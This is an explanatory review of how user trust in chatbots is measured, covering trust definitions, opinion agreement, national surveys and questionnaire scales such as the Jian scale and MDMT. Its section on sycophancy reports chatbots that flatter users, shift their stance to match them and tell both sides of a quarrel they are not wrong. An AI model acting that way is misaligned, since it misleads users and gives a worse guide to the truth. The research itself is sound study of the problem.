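# User trust in chatbots: how it is measured and how shared opinions affect the ratings

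## What is trust in a chatbot, and how could shared opinions affect its measurement?

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to questions in ordinary language. Most now run on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. People use chatbots to look up facts, draft letters and discuss politics, and researchers in psychology and computer science study how much users trust the answers. Usually, participants chat for a few minutes and then rate how much they agree with statements about the chatbot's reliability. The problem is that these ratings also seem to depend on whether the chatbot agreed with the participant.

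Suppose two chatbots get their facts right equally often. A user who favours higher taxes on the rich discusses the policy with each. One chatbot's replies support the tax and the other's oppose it. The user rates the supportive chatbot four out of five for trustworthiness and the other three out of five. Something other than a difference in accuracy must explain the gap in ratings.

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, ran a similar experiment with 1,000 people in Britain. They gave a chatbot hidden instructions to argue for or against one of five motions, such as higher taxes on the rich, and participants talked with it for three to five minutes. Participants trusted the chatbot more when its position matched the opinion they had reported beforehand. The researchers did not score the accuracy of the chatbot's claims,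 so equal accuracy in the imagined case remains an assumption.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The best-known definition of trust comes from research on workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". People who trust expect the other party to do something that matters to them, and are willing to depend on it whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. A farmer who plants a crop also has something to lose, but under this definition the farmer is taking a risk on the rain rather than trusting it, because the weather is not a party to any relationship.

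Mayer and colleagues had in mind a party whom the trusting person perceives as acting by choice, and a chatbot may not fit that description. In *Trust in automation*, a review of how people use automatic systems, Lee and See (2004) pointed out that machines have no intentions of their own, although people may ascribe motives to them as they take on human characteristics such as speech. They defined trust as a person's attitude that someone else or a machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose.

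The change from "willingness" to "attitude" matters for measurement. In Lee and See's model, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect intentions and behaviour, so a researcher who defines trust as either one will measure those influences too. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* that researchers who study trust in machines have widely accepted the attitude definition, while those who study trust between people more often define it as willingness. Trust in a chatbot is therefore the user's attitude that they can depend on it when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain.

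Many chatbot experiments only loosely meet the "at stake" part of this definition. Eder and colleagues chose low-stakes topics to limit any lasting harm from persuasion, and a participant in a ten-minute survey loses nothing if the chatbot is wrong. A rating from such a study is closer to a prediction of how much the participant would trust the chatbot than to a measure of trust when they have something to lose.

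A chatbot's trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would justify trusting it, above all accuracy and honesty. Users see these qualities only imperfectly, and their trust depends on what they perceive. Mayer and colleagues sorted these perceptions into ability (skill in the matter at hand), benevolence (wanting to do the trusting person good) and integrity (keeping to principles that person finds acceptable). Lee and See described rough counterparts for machines, namely how well the system performs, how it works and what its designers built it for. But Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, note that although machines have abilities, people may not see benevolence or integrity in them.

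Shared opinions can affect trust through the perceptions of benevolence and integrity. Mayer and colleagues gave the example of an employee who finds that a new supervisor has similar attitudes and preferences, and who then perceives the supervisor as more benevolent. Integrity in their sense also depends on whether the trusting person accepts the other's principles, and people may well not accept a political opponent's. Neither judgement has much to do with how often the supervisor, or the chatbot, gets the facts right. Ability is specific to a task, so Mayer and colleagues insisted that asking whether someone trusts a person requires a further question, "trust them to do what?" Agreeing with a chatbot about tax is little evidence that it can help with a drug dose.

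Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the chatbot's accuracy. Lee and See called trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Overtrust contributed to the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. Distrust led operators in some paper mills to reject automatic controllers that could have helped them. In the tax example the two chatbots are equally accurate, so a user with calibrated trust would rate them the same, and at least one of the two differing ratings must be too high or too low. We can't tell which from the ratings alone, because four points out of five does not correspond to any particular share of correct answers.

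Reliance is the behaviour of following a chatbot's advice or handing it a decision. Trust makes reliance more likely, but each can occur without the other. Lee and See described operators who trust an automatic system and mean to use it but do not, because they have no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Similarly, an accountant may be sure that a chatbot would get a routine calculation right and still do it by hand, because typing in the figures would take longer. Mayer and colleagues discussed how people can also cooperate without trust when they have no alternative. A traveller with a cancelled flight may think poorly of the airline's chatbot but follow its rebooking instructions because no human agent is on duty at midnight.

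*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people who searched for information with a chatbot, shows that their behaviour can depend on several things besides trust. Participants who trusted chatbots more accepted its answers more often, whether the answers were right or wrong. But participants accepted fewer answers when they thought the question was too difficult for the chatbot, and this judgement predicted their behaviour better than whether the answer was correct. More confident participants were also less likely to accept wrong answers. Using a simple count of accepted answers to measure trust would therefore capture these other influences too.

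### Shared opinions and sycophancy

A stance is the position that a chatbot takes on a question. Opinion agreement is a match between that stance and the user's position, so the same chatbot can agree with one user and disagree with another. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, 447 participants talked with a chatbot on their side of the motion and 428 with a chatbot on the other side. The instructions about what to argue did not depend on the participant's side.

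A persona is a consistent manner or viewpoint given to a chatbot, usually through a system prompt (written instructions that the user does not see). Eder and colleagues gave each of their personas a position on the motion and an outgoing or reserved way of talking. Separating the two is useful because a user may like the tone and not care about the opinion. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, also distinguished what a chatbot says from how it says it. Their chatbot praised some participants for their thoughtful concerns about driverless cars and used a plain, factual tone with others.

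Sun and Wang also varied whether the chatbot adjusted its position to what the participant had said, which Eder and colleagues held fixed. It did so in half of the conversations and kept a balanced view in the other half. In their example, the chatbot first mentions both the promise and the problems of driverless cars. When the user replies that the cars are risky, the chatbot compliments the user and dwells on the risks.

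When a chatbot changes its answer to match the view of a user who supports a tax, the user sees a chatbot that agrees, just as they would if it had been instructed to always argue for the tax. But the user could learn different things from the two kinds of agreement. A chatbot with a fixed pro-tax position would have given anyone the same answer. An answer changed to match the user mainly reflects what they have just typed, and an opponent of the tax would have received the opposite one.

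Researchers call this second pattern sycophancy when the chatbot agrees with, flatters or validates the user regardless of the merits. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) proposed that a reply is sycophantic when it meets three conditions: the user has given a cue, such as an opinion or a complaint about an earlier reply; the chatbot has moved towards that cue; and the move has made the reply a worse guide to the truth, for instance by dropping a needed correction or leaving out relevant alternatives. Under this rule, agreement alone is not sycophancy, and neither is changing an answer in response to new evidence.

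Sycophancy is easiest to demonstrate on questions with a known answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses the problem 18 − 12. If the user says the answer is 6 and the chatbot agrees, the agreement is genuine. The agreement is sycophantic if the chatbot accepts a user's answer of 5 but gives 6 when nobody has suggested an answer. Questions about tax policy have no such known answer, but researchers can still present the same issue to a chatbot from opposite sides. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did this with personal quarrels. They presented each quarrel once from each party's perspective and counted how often the chatbot told both parties that they were not in the wrong.

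Their other tests show that a designer can easily change how often a chatbot agrees with users. On one set of opinion questions, a chatbot told to put accuracy first agreed with the user's stated view 54.8% of the time, while the same underlying model agreed 89.5% of the time when told to put agreement and validation first.

A user in a single conversation cannot make such comparisons, but can sometimes see the chatbot adopt their opinion. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked with a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion. One participant, whose chatbot was supposed to oppose them, said it "doesn't seem the most reliable, because it changed its opinion to mine". Only two people in that group made this complaint, so it is weak evidence about users in general, but it shows that agreement can reduce trust in a chatbot when the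 user notices that it changed its opinion to match theirs.

### Three claims about agreement and trust

If a survey finds more trust among users who share their chatbot's opinions, the chatbot's accuracy could explain both the agreement and the trust. A chatbot that gets its facts right will tend to agree with well-informed users and also earn their trust. Accuracy would then be a confounder, a factor that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect and so creates a misleading link between them. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, give the example of age, which raises the risk of both Alzheimer's disease and death. User attitudes, meaning people's existing political views and opinions about AI, can confound a survey in the same way.

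A mediator is a step through which a cause produces its effect. In Schuler and colleagues' example, social and economic status affects heart disease partly by influencing what people eat, so diet is a mediator. Sun and Wang proposed two mediators with opposite effects on trust. A chatbot that adapts to the user's opinion should provoke less of the irritation people feel when someone pushes a view on them, which should raise trust, but it may also seem insincere, which should lower it.

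Researchers can seldom tell from data alone which role a factor plays. For example, agreement may make the chatbot seem competent to the user, and that impression may then raise trust, which would make the impression a mediator. Or the user may have found the chatbot competent first, and therefore both adopted its opinion and trusted it. Schuler and colleagues warn that statistical analysis generally cannot distinguish these roles, so researchers have to argue for one from what they know about the situation.

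Discussions of agreeable chatbots often fail to distinguish three claims that need different evidence: that agreement raises trust ratings, that it does so for reasons unrelated to accuracy, and that the resulting trust is unjustified.

An experimenter can test whether agreement raises ratings by randomly assigning the chatbot's stance and comparing the ratings of users who share it with those of users who do not, as Eder and colleagues did. The result depends on what the agreeing chatbot is compared with. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, a chatbot that reinforced people's opinions got an average trust score of 5.17, one that opposed them got 4.56, and a balanced one got 5.49. People may therefore be marking down disagreement more than they are rewarding agreement.

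It is harder to establish whether the reasons have anything to do with accuracy. Participants in the experiment by Eder and colleagues also found the chatbot more competent when it shared their opinion. They may have simply liked it more and rated it higher on everything, or they may have taken its agreement as a sign that it knew the subject, which is sometimes a reasonable inference. Naveed and Fain warn that a favourable rating may reflect agreement rather than accurate or useful feedback, but a difference in ratings alone is not enough to tell which. To show that the difference reflects agreement, a study has to vary agreement while users have the same information about the chatbot's accuracy, and find that the ratings still differ.

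Ratings alone cannot show that users' trust is unjustified, because that depends on the chatbot as well as the user. Someone also has to check the chatbot's answers on the kind of task people would rely on it for, and ask what evidence those people had for trusting it. For example, a user might trust a chatbot highly only because it shares her politics, while the chatbot happens to be right 95 times in 100. Her level of trust is about right, but her reason for it is poor. This would become apparent only if the chatbot got worse but kept agreeing with her, since her reason for trusting it would not change.

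## How do surveys ask about trust in chatbots, and which users report more of it?

Researchers usually measure a population's trust in chatbots by asking a sample of people directly. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults online in December 2025. They first explained what an AI chatbot is and named examples such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Participants then rated how much they trusted chatbots for information on a topic, choosing from "not at all", "not very much", "somewhat" and "very much". They rated five other sources on the same scale: experts on the topic, friends and family, Google or another search engine, newspapers and television, and social media.

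The researchers randomly assigned each participant two of six topics, so the figures for any one topic come from about a third of the sample. People who had never used a chatbot also answered.

| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
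| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

Most of the people in the middle column chose "somewhat", so trust is widespread but not strong. On every topic, participants trusted chatbots less than experts and search engines, but more than social media or newspapers and television. They also trusted friends and family more than chatbots, except on climate change. Chatbots and search engines overlap, though, because search engines now often show AI-written summaries above their results. A participant who rated Google may have been thinking of one of these summaries.

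### Why other polls find less trust

For AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), pollsters asked 1,036 American adults in July and August how much they trusted 15 sources for information about the government. Only 7% trusted AI chatbots "a great deal" or "quite a bit". Chatbots came last, behind social media and every kind of newspaper and television news. British participants had ranked these news sources below chatbots.

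Part of the gap comes from which answers the pollsters counted as trust. AP-NORC did not count another 22% of Americans who trusted chatbots "a moderate amount". Including them would bring the total to 29%, which is still less than half the British figure for elections or public services.

The samples differ too. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and 92.7% of their participants had used a chatbot, compared with 58% of the British public in an Ipsos study for the BBC that they cite. People who use chatbots trust them more, so the survey probably overstates the public's trust. A YouGov poll from July 2025 also suggests this. It found that just 14% of Britons trust chatbots as a source of facts, according to Workplace Journal's *Most Brits who use AI do not trust chatbots for work information* (2025). Nationality therefore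 can't explain all of the difference between the British and American surveys.

The wording of the question also matters. In February, YouGov (2026) asked Americans simply whether they trust AI. A few weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked whether they trust it for particular tasks, such as providing accurate information. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how often people think they can trust AI-generated information.

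| What Americans rated in 2026 | Pollster | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI to provide accurate information | YouGov | A great deal or a fair amount | 47% |
| Trust in AI | YouGov | A great deal or a fair amount | 35% |
| Trust in AI to make unbiased decisions | YouGov | A great deal or a fair amount | 32% |
| Trust in AI to make ethical decisions | YouGov | A great deal or a fair amount | 23% |
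| How often they can trust information generated by AI | Quinnipiac University | Most or almost all of the time | 21% |
| How often results from AI chat programs are factual | AP-NORC | Always or often | 16% |
| Confidence that information from AI, chatbots or search results is reliable and factual | AP-NORC | Extremely or very confident | 9% |
| Trust in AI chatbots for information about the government | AP-NORC | A great deal or quite a bit | 7% |

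Most people do not think first of chatbots when asked about "AI". When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults what type of AI first comes to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots and science fiction, and 7% images and videos. Mayer and colleagues' question, "trust them to do what?", also applies here. In YouGov's spring survey, the same people were twice as likely to trust AI with accurate information as with ethical decisions, so someone asked only whether they trust "AI" has to guess which task is meant. Gallup asks whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and a person who thinks a chatbot's answers are excellent could still say no.

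The answer options can affect the results as much as the wording of the question. YouGov and Quinnipiac University asked about trust in information from AI about a week apart and got 47% and 21%. A person who thinks that AI gets two answers in three right might reasonably tell YouGov that they trust it "a fair amount" and tell Quinnipiac that they can trust it "only some of the time". The AP-NORC figure of 9% also depends on which answers are counted. A further 41% were "somewhat confident" in information from AI, so the share of Americans who are confident in it could accurately be reported as 9% or 50%.

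These percentages are therefore more useful for comparing groups who answered the same question than for stating an overall level of trust in chatbots, which none of them measures.

### Regular users, older people and the political right

In the British survey, regular use predicted trust better than any other factor Enock and Margetts examined. They compared regular users, who used a chatbot at least once a week, with everyone else, adjusting for age, gender, education and political orientation. They describe regular users as between 3.27 times (elections) and 4.54 times (legal matters) more likely to trust chatbots at least somewhat.

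Those figures are odds ratios, which are easy to misread as ratios of percentages. The odds are the number of people who trust chatbots divided by the number who don't. If 50 in every 100 people who rarely or never use chatbots trusted them on legal matters, the odds for that group would be 1. Odds 4.54 times as high would mean that about 82 in every 100 regular users trust them, which is about 1.6 times the share in the first group.

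Some people probably come to trust chatbots by using them, but trust can also lead to use. Among Americans who do not use chatbots, 45% told Pew Research Center that a major reason was that they don't trust chatbots to give accurate information, and another 30% called it a minor reason. In the British survey, non-regular users also include people who tried a chatbot, got poor answers and gave up. Their inclusion would widen the trust gap between regular users and others even if using a chatbot never made anyone more trusting.

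A third factor, such as enthusiasm for new technology, could lead people both to try chatbots early and to trust them. Regular users scored nearly 19 points higher than other participants on a 100-point scale of whether chatbots will do more good than harm. Enock and Margetts did not account for this enthusiasm when they compared trust between the groups, so it may be a confounder.

More experience with chatbots does not always go with more trust. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* compared people who look up facts with AI by how often they encounter "hallucinations" (false statements that the AI presents as fact). Of those who encountered them very or fairly often, 21% gave chatbots at least 6 out of 10 for trust, against 35% of those who encountered them rarely or never. This is some evidence that ratings respond to accuracy, though only to errors that users noticed.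 But people who already distrust chatbots may also check the answers more carefully and so find more mistakes. Researchers would have to follow the same people from before they started using chatbots, or give access to a randomly chosen group, to separate these explanations.

The link between age and trust is less clear. In the British survey, each extra decade of age went with 12–14% higher odds of trusting chatbots on elections, legal matters and health. American polls, however, show more trust among younger adults. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 26% of adults born from 1997 onwards said they can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, compared with 15% of those born between 1946 and 1964.

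Both results can be right, because younger people use AI far more. In Britain, YouGov found that 58% of people aged 18 to 24 use AI tools frequently, compared with 19% of those aged 55 and over. Quinnipiac's percentages reflect that difference, while Enock and Margetts compared older and younger people after adjusting for regular use. A 70-year-old who consults a chatbot every week may trust it more than a 25-year-old who does the same, even if 70-year-olds as a whole trust chatbots less. The older people who join a website like Prolific may also be unusually comfortable with technology.

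Political position was less strongly linked to trust than chatbot use was. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), and each 10 points further right was associated with 11–12% higher odds of trusting chatbots on elections, legal matters and personal relationships. If this increase is constant across the scale, someone at 75 has roughly 70–75% higher odds than someone at 25. Enock and Margetts found no clear link between political position and trust on climate change, health or public services.

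American polls give mixed results on whether trust in AI differs by party. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell YouGov that they trust AI, but Quinnipiac University found almost no gap in trust in AI-generated information, which 19% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats trust most or almost all of the time. These figures compare users by party but don't account for the chatbot's stance, so they can't show whether people trust a chatbot more when its politics match theirs.

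### Conspiracy beliefs and a balanced news chatbot

*Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots* (Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which people who believe in conspiracy theories trusted a chatbot that presented several viewpoints on climate change. The researchers had expected them to distrust it, because such people tend to distrust science and established sources of news.

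The study's chatbot, Infobot, worked more like a menu than like ChatGPT. It showed eight news headlines about climate change, and participants clicked on a headline to read a summary of the article. Four articles took the mainstream view and four opposed it, including two that alleged a secret plot. After reading at least four summaries, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I believe that this chatbot is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale.

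In the first study, 84 Americans with strong conspiracy beliefs gave the chatbot an average trust score of 5.48, and 93 with weak ones gave it 4.39. But the researchers had selected people by how strongly they believed in conspiracies in general, about matters such as government misconduct and aliens. The two groups believed equally in human-caused global warming, so the mainstream articles may not have contradicted the conspiracy believers' views.

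The second study fixed this by selecting people for their beliefs about climate change, such as the belief that the human role in it is a hoax. The result was similar, with scores of 5.54 among 23 believers and 4.54 among 35 non-believers. Both groups were small, and Dubey and colleagues left everyone between the two ends of the range out of the comparison.

They suggest that the believers felt ignored by mainstream media and welcomed a source that gave their side equal space. If so, a balanced chatbot is more agreeable to some users than to others. Infobot's headlines offer far more support than most newspapers do to someone who thinks climate change is a hoax, and less to someone who accepts the science.

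That explanation is plausible, but the studies did not test it. All the participants used the same balanced chatbot, so there was no one-sided version to compare it with. The believers were also more conservative in both studies, and much younger in the first. Before using the chatbot, participants read that news chatbots offer "a balanced selection of news items", which may have raised some of the ratings by itself.

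The higher trust also does not mean that the chatbot gave believers a better picture of the science. In *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, Dubey told Dolan (2026) that scientists do not genuinely dispute climate change, and that presenting the two sides together risks "creating a false equivalence".

### Did respondents have accuracy or agreement in mind?

A survey's average trust rating can combine answers that people gave for quite different reasons. Of two people who say they trust chatbots "somewhat" on elections, one might have asked when the polls close and found that the answer was right, while the other might have asked about the parties' tax plans and liked what the chatbot said about her own party's.

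The 63% average for elections doesn't show whether people trust chatbots more when the chatbots agree with them. For example, half of the participants might use a chatbot that mostly agrees with their politics, and half one that mostly disagrees. If 63% of each half trust chatbots, agreement makes no difference. If 83% of the first half and 43% of the second do, agreement makes a big difference, but the average is still 63%. Enock and Margetts recorded only political orientation. To tell these cases apart, they would also have needed to know what the chatbots had told people, whether it was true and whether the participants already believed it.

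Asking a more specific question helps a little, because people distinguish accuracy from other merits. Healthcare Dive reports that in a Pew Research Center survey on getting health information from chatbots, 18% rated them extremely or very accurate, while nearly half called them very convenient. If a survey asks only about trust, people can base their answer on either accuracy or convenience. But even when a survey asks about accuracy, people may give higher ratings to chatbots that agree with them, since they can only judge an answer against what they already believe unless they look it up.

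Researchers could instead ask people directly whether agreement matters to them. AP-NORC asked a similar question about what makes information factual. Only 21% said it was extremely or very important that the information includes things they agree with, and 49% said it was not important, while 71% wanted an explanation of how the information was gathered. These answers show what people think should matter. Someone can sincerely reject agreement as a test of truth and still, without noticing, give a higher rating to a chatbot that agrees with them.

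## What do trust questionnaires measure?

A poll usually has one or two questions about trust. In experiments, researchers more often use a scale, which is a set of statements or words that participants rate. The researchers then combine the ratings into a score. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires to measure it.

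### How researchers build and check a scale

Each statement or word on a scale is called an item. Using several items reduces the effect of a badly worded one and lets researchers check whether people answer related items in similar ways.

A factor is a group of questionnaire items whose ratings rise and fall together. For example, participants who give a chatbot a high rating for "reliable" may also tend to give it one for "dependable", and the same may be true of "sincere" and "honest". If ratings for the first pair are only weakly related to ratings for the second, the four items form two factors. Researchers usually look for factors in one sample and then test whether the same grouping fits the answers of a second sample.

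Internal consistency is how closely the items in a group go together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items that vary by similar amounts and have an average correlation of *r*, it is:

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Alpha is close to 1 when each person answers all the items in much the same way, but it also rises with the number of items. An average correlation of 0.57 between items gives an alpha of 0.80 for three items and 0.94 for twelve. A long scale can therefore have a high alpha even if its items form two factors.

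A high alpha also doesn't show that the items measure trust. Ratings of how "pleasant", "likeable" and "friendly" a chatbot is would probably be very consistent, and a researcher could label the result "trust". To test a scale's validity, researchers check whether its scores correlate with things that should accompany trust, such as an intention to use the system. They also check whether the scale measures something distinct from related attitudes, such as liking. One way is to make a chatbot less accurate without changing its manner, and see whether trust scores fall more than liking scores.

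### The Jian scale and its three-item version

The most widely used trust scale in AI research is older than modern chatbots. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues designed it for automated systems in general. They described it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), and it appeared in a journal in 2000. They asked 120 students how strongly 96 words were related to trust or distrust. Another 30 people compared 30 of the words in pairs for similarity. The researchers then grouped similar words and wrote 12 statements based on the groups.

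Five of the statements are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven are positive, such as "The system has integrity", "The system is reliable" and "I can trust the system". Participants rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). To get a single score, researchers subtract their rating of each negative statement from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then average all 12 numbers.

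Nobody used or rated an actual system in these studies. The HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue in which experts review scales for research on people and robots, notes that the developers did not report how they turned words into statements and that it is unclear whether they tested the statements.

The single score rests on the finding that trust and distrust are opposites, with a correlation of about −0.95. But this correlation was across words, so it shows that people don't associate a word they link with trust, such as "loyalty", with distrust. A person can still have reasons both to trust and to distrust the same chatbot.

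Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on 1,485 Americans, who each watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. Some saw a chatbot answer simple questions correctly, for example that a mouse is smaller than an elephant. Others saw a chatbot claim that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The accurate chatbot scored 4.57 on the positive items and the inaccurate one 2.00, so the scale picks up blatant errors. A single factor fitted the participants' ratings poorly. Separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better, although one of the main measures of fit was still outside the recommended range.

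They give the example of a chatbot that writes good poems but gets scientific references wrong. An experienced user might both trust and distrust it, while a newcomer has no basis for either. If the newcomer answers 2 to all 12 items and the experienced user answers 6, their single scores are 3.7 and 4.3, so two very different users both seem to have moderate trust in the chatbot.

Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the two factors may partly result from the wording, because people can respond differently to positive and negative statements. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the original scale skews answers towards positive ratings, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. If the skew raises everyone's ratings equally, it makes people look more trusting than they are, but it can't explain a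 difference in ratings between a chatbot that agrees with them and one that disagrees.

Twelve items are too many to answer repeatedly during a task, so McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, made a shorter version, the Short Trust in Automation Scale. Participants rate three statements from 1 to 7, and the score is the average:

- "I am confident in the AI assistant"
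- "The AI assistant is reliable"
- "I can trust the AI assistant"

McGrath and colleagues chose these items partly because they correlated strongly with the other items and with people's intention to use the system. The integrity items did less well, and none were included in the short version, which has an alpha of 0.97.

The questionnaire was then tested with stories about an assistant that recommends phone plans. Participants gave an average score of 5.22 if the assistant had recommended a good plan and 2.66 if the plan had poor reception and too little data. In another study, the assistant either ranked the plans by quality or listed paying companies first without telling the customer. The average scores were 5.30 and 2.92, even though no item on the questionnaire mentions integrity. But the customer who saw the paid ranking also ended up with an unnecessarily expensive plan, so participants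 had reason to consider the assistant unreliable as well as dishonest.

### One user's score on the MDMT

*Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes a scale designed for robots, AI systems, people and even animals. The MDMT separates performance trust, the expectation that something will do its job well, from moral trust, the expectation that it will behave honestly and ethically. Malle and Ullman began with 62 words and expected them to fall into these two groups, but participants' ratings suggested four: reliable, capable, ethical and sincere.

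The first version, which Ullman and Malle (2019) published as *MDMT*, has four items for each group. Participants rate each item from 0 (not at all) to 7 (very), or choose "Does Not Fit" if it makes no sense for the thing they are rating. The scorer leaves those items out of the average.

Imagine a user whose chatbot has argued sincerely, as she sees it, for the tax she supports, but has got several figures wrong.

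| Subscale | Her ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliable 4, predictable 5, someone you can count on 4, consistent 3 | 4.00 |
| Capable | Capable 4, skilled 4, competent 4, meticulous 2 | 3.50 |
| Ethical | Ethical 6, respectable 7, principled 6, has integrity 6 | 6.25 |
| Sincere | Sincere 7, genuine 6, candid 7, authentic "Does Not Fit" | 6.67 |

Her performance trust is the average of the first eight ratings, 3.75. Her moral trust is the average of the other seven, 6.43. Averaging all 15 gives 5.0, which looks like fairly strong trust. A user who rated every item 5 would get the same result, and so could one who found the chatbot brilliant but insincere. Her performance score of 3.75 is probably the more useful number for predicting whether she would let the chatbot work out a drug dose.

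The second version of the MDMT adds a subscale for benevolence, with items such as "kind" and "considerate". *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists all the subscale's items. Moral trust now has 12 items and performance trust 8, so a plain average of all 20 gives moral trust 60% of the weight. With the same scores of 3.75 for performance trust and 6.43 for moral trust, the imaginary user's overall average would rise to 5.4 without any change in what she thinks of the chatbot.

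*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) shows why the separate scores can matter. After a robot did something intended to damage trust, participants' moral trust fell significantly, but their performance trust did not change significantly. Only 14 people's answers were usable, so the experiment could easily have missed a real fall in performance trust.

People may not distinguish all five subscales when they rate a particular robot or chatbot. Malle and Ullman report that correlations between subscales are often above 0.50 and that analyses typically find only two factors. But in an experiment for Ullman's dissertation, information about kindness changed the benevolence ratings more than the others, which suggests that ratings on the subscales can diverge when people learn something specific.

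*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) also points out that the scale may not work reliably when people interact with a real robot, because its developers relied on online word-sorting and written descriptions of robots. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), the paper on the first version reported no test of validity. The database's entry for the second version (2024) says the later paper reported none either, but notes that Ullman's dissertation contains much of the missing detail.

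### A scale for large language models

De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, developed the Trust-In-LLMs Index for large language models (LLMs). They started from a theory about co-workers that distinguishes trust based on an emotional bond from trust based on judgements of competence. They surveyed 1,000 Americans, but only 521 had ever used an LLM. They looked for factors in the answers of 260 of these users and checked them against the answers of the other 261.

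The final version has six items, which people rate from 1 to 5. Three form a factor that De Duro and colleagues named "closeness". These items concern whether people would be dismayed if they suddenly couldn't talk to an LLM, whether they expect a caring response to worries about their wellbeing, and whether they spend plenty of time improving their prompts.

The other factor is called "reliance", although its items are self-reports rather than observations of behavior. One is about whether careless work by LLMs makes people's jobs harder. The others are "I tend to trust LLMs more than other people" and "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine".

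That last item is hard to interpret. Someone who trusts LLMs but checks everything would agree with it, and so might someone who doesn't trust them much. A high rating still counts as more trust. De Duro and colleagues suggest that participants may have responded mainly to the first half of the sentence.

They also dropped the only item about accuracy, which stated that LLMs mostly work competently and "without hallucinations". Its ratings were related to both factors, and the researchers argue that the other reliance items already contain the same information. But only one of those items, on careless work, is about output quality, so users' scores might not change much if LLMs became more accurate.

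The alphas were 0.89 for closeness and 0.78 for reliance, which is good for three items each. However, the two factors correlated at 0.94 in the second sample, so people who scored high on one nearly always scored high on the other. Some statistics supported a single factor, and De Duro and colleagues kept two partly because of the theory. They compared the scores with personality and flexible thinking, but not with liking or another trust scale, so it isn't clear that "closeness" differs from being fond of LLMs.

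The six ratings add up to a total between 6 and 30. Users averaged 14.55 and people who had never used an LLM averaged 7.42. Some of this gap comes from the items themselves, since a person who has never used an LLM can't have spent time on prompts or miss talking to one.

### Where shared opinions could affect the scores

The scales differ in how much of each scale is about a chatbot's character. The table sorts their items by wording into those about character or closeness, those about performance, and general ones such as "I can trust the system". The sorting is approximate because some items fit more than one group. The last column shows how much a plain average of all the items would change if sharing the user's opinion improved each character or closeness rating by one point and didn't affect the others.

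| Scale | Character or closeness | Performance | General | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Short Trust in Automation Scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| MDMT, first version | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| MDMT, second version | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Trust-In-LLMs Index | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

Two experiments could therefore find different effects of agreement just because they used different scales.

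Judgements of integrity depend partly on whether the user accepts the chatbot's principles, so a user can reasonably give a chatbot a higher rating for character, such as by calling it "principled", because it defends her principles. Researchers would be wrong to treat that rating as evidence that she considers the chatbot accurate.

Questionnaire items about honesty may also measure how much people like the chatbot. When Jian and colleagues analysed how people related words to trust in machines, they found "honesty" in a group with "love", "friendship" and "loyalty", and "reliability" in a different group with "trustworthy" and "entrust". That analysis concerned the meanings of words, so it is only a hint about how people rate chatbots.

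Disagreement with a chatbot can lower its trust score on the Jian scale through the negative items. A participant who hears a chatbot argue against her view may suspect that someone built it to push an agenda, and give a high rating to "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output", even if she has no complaint about its facts.

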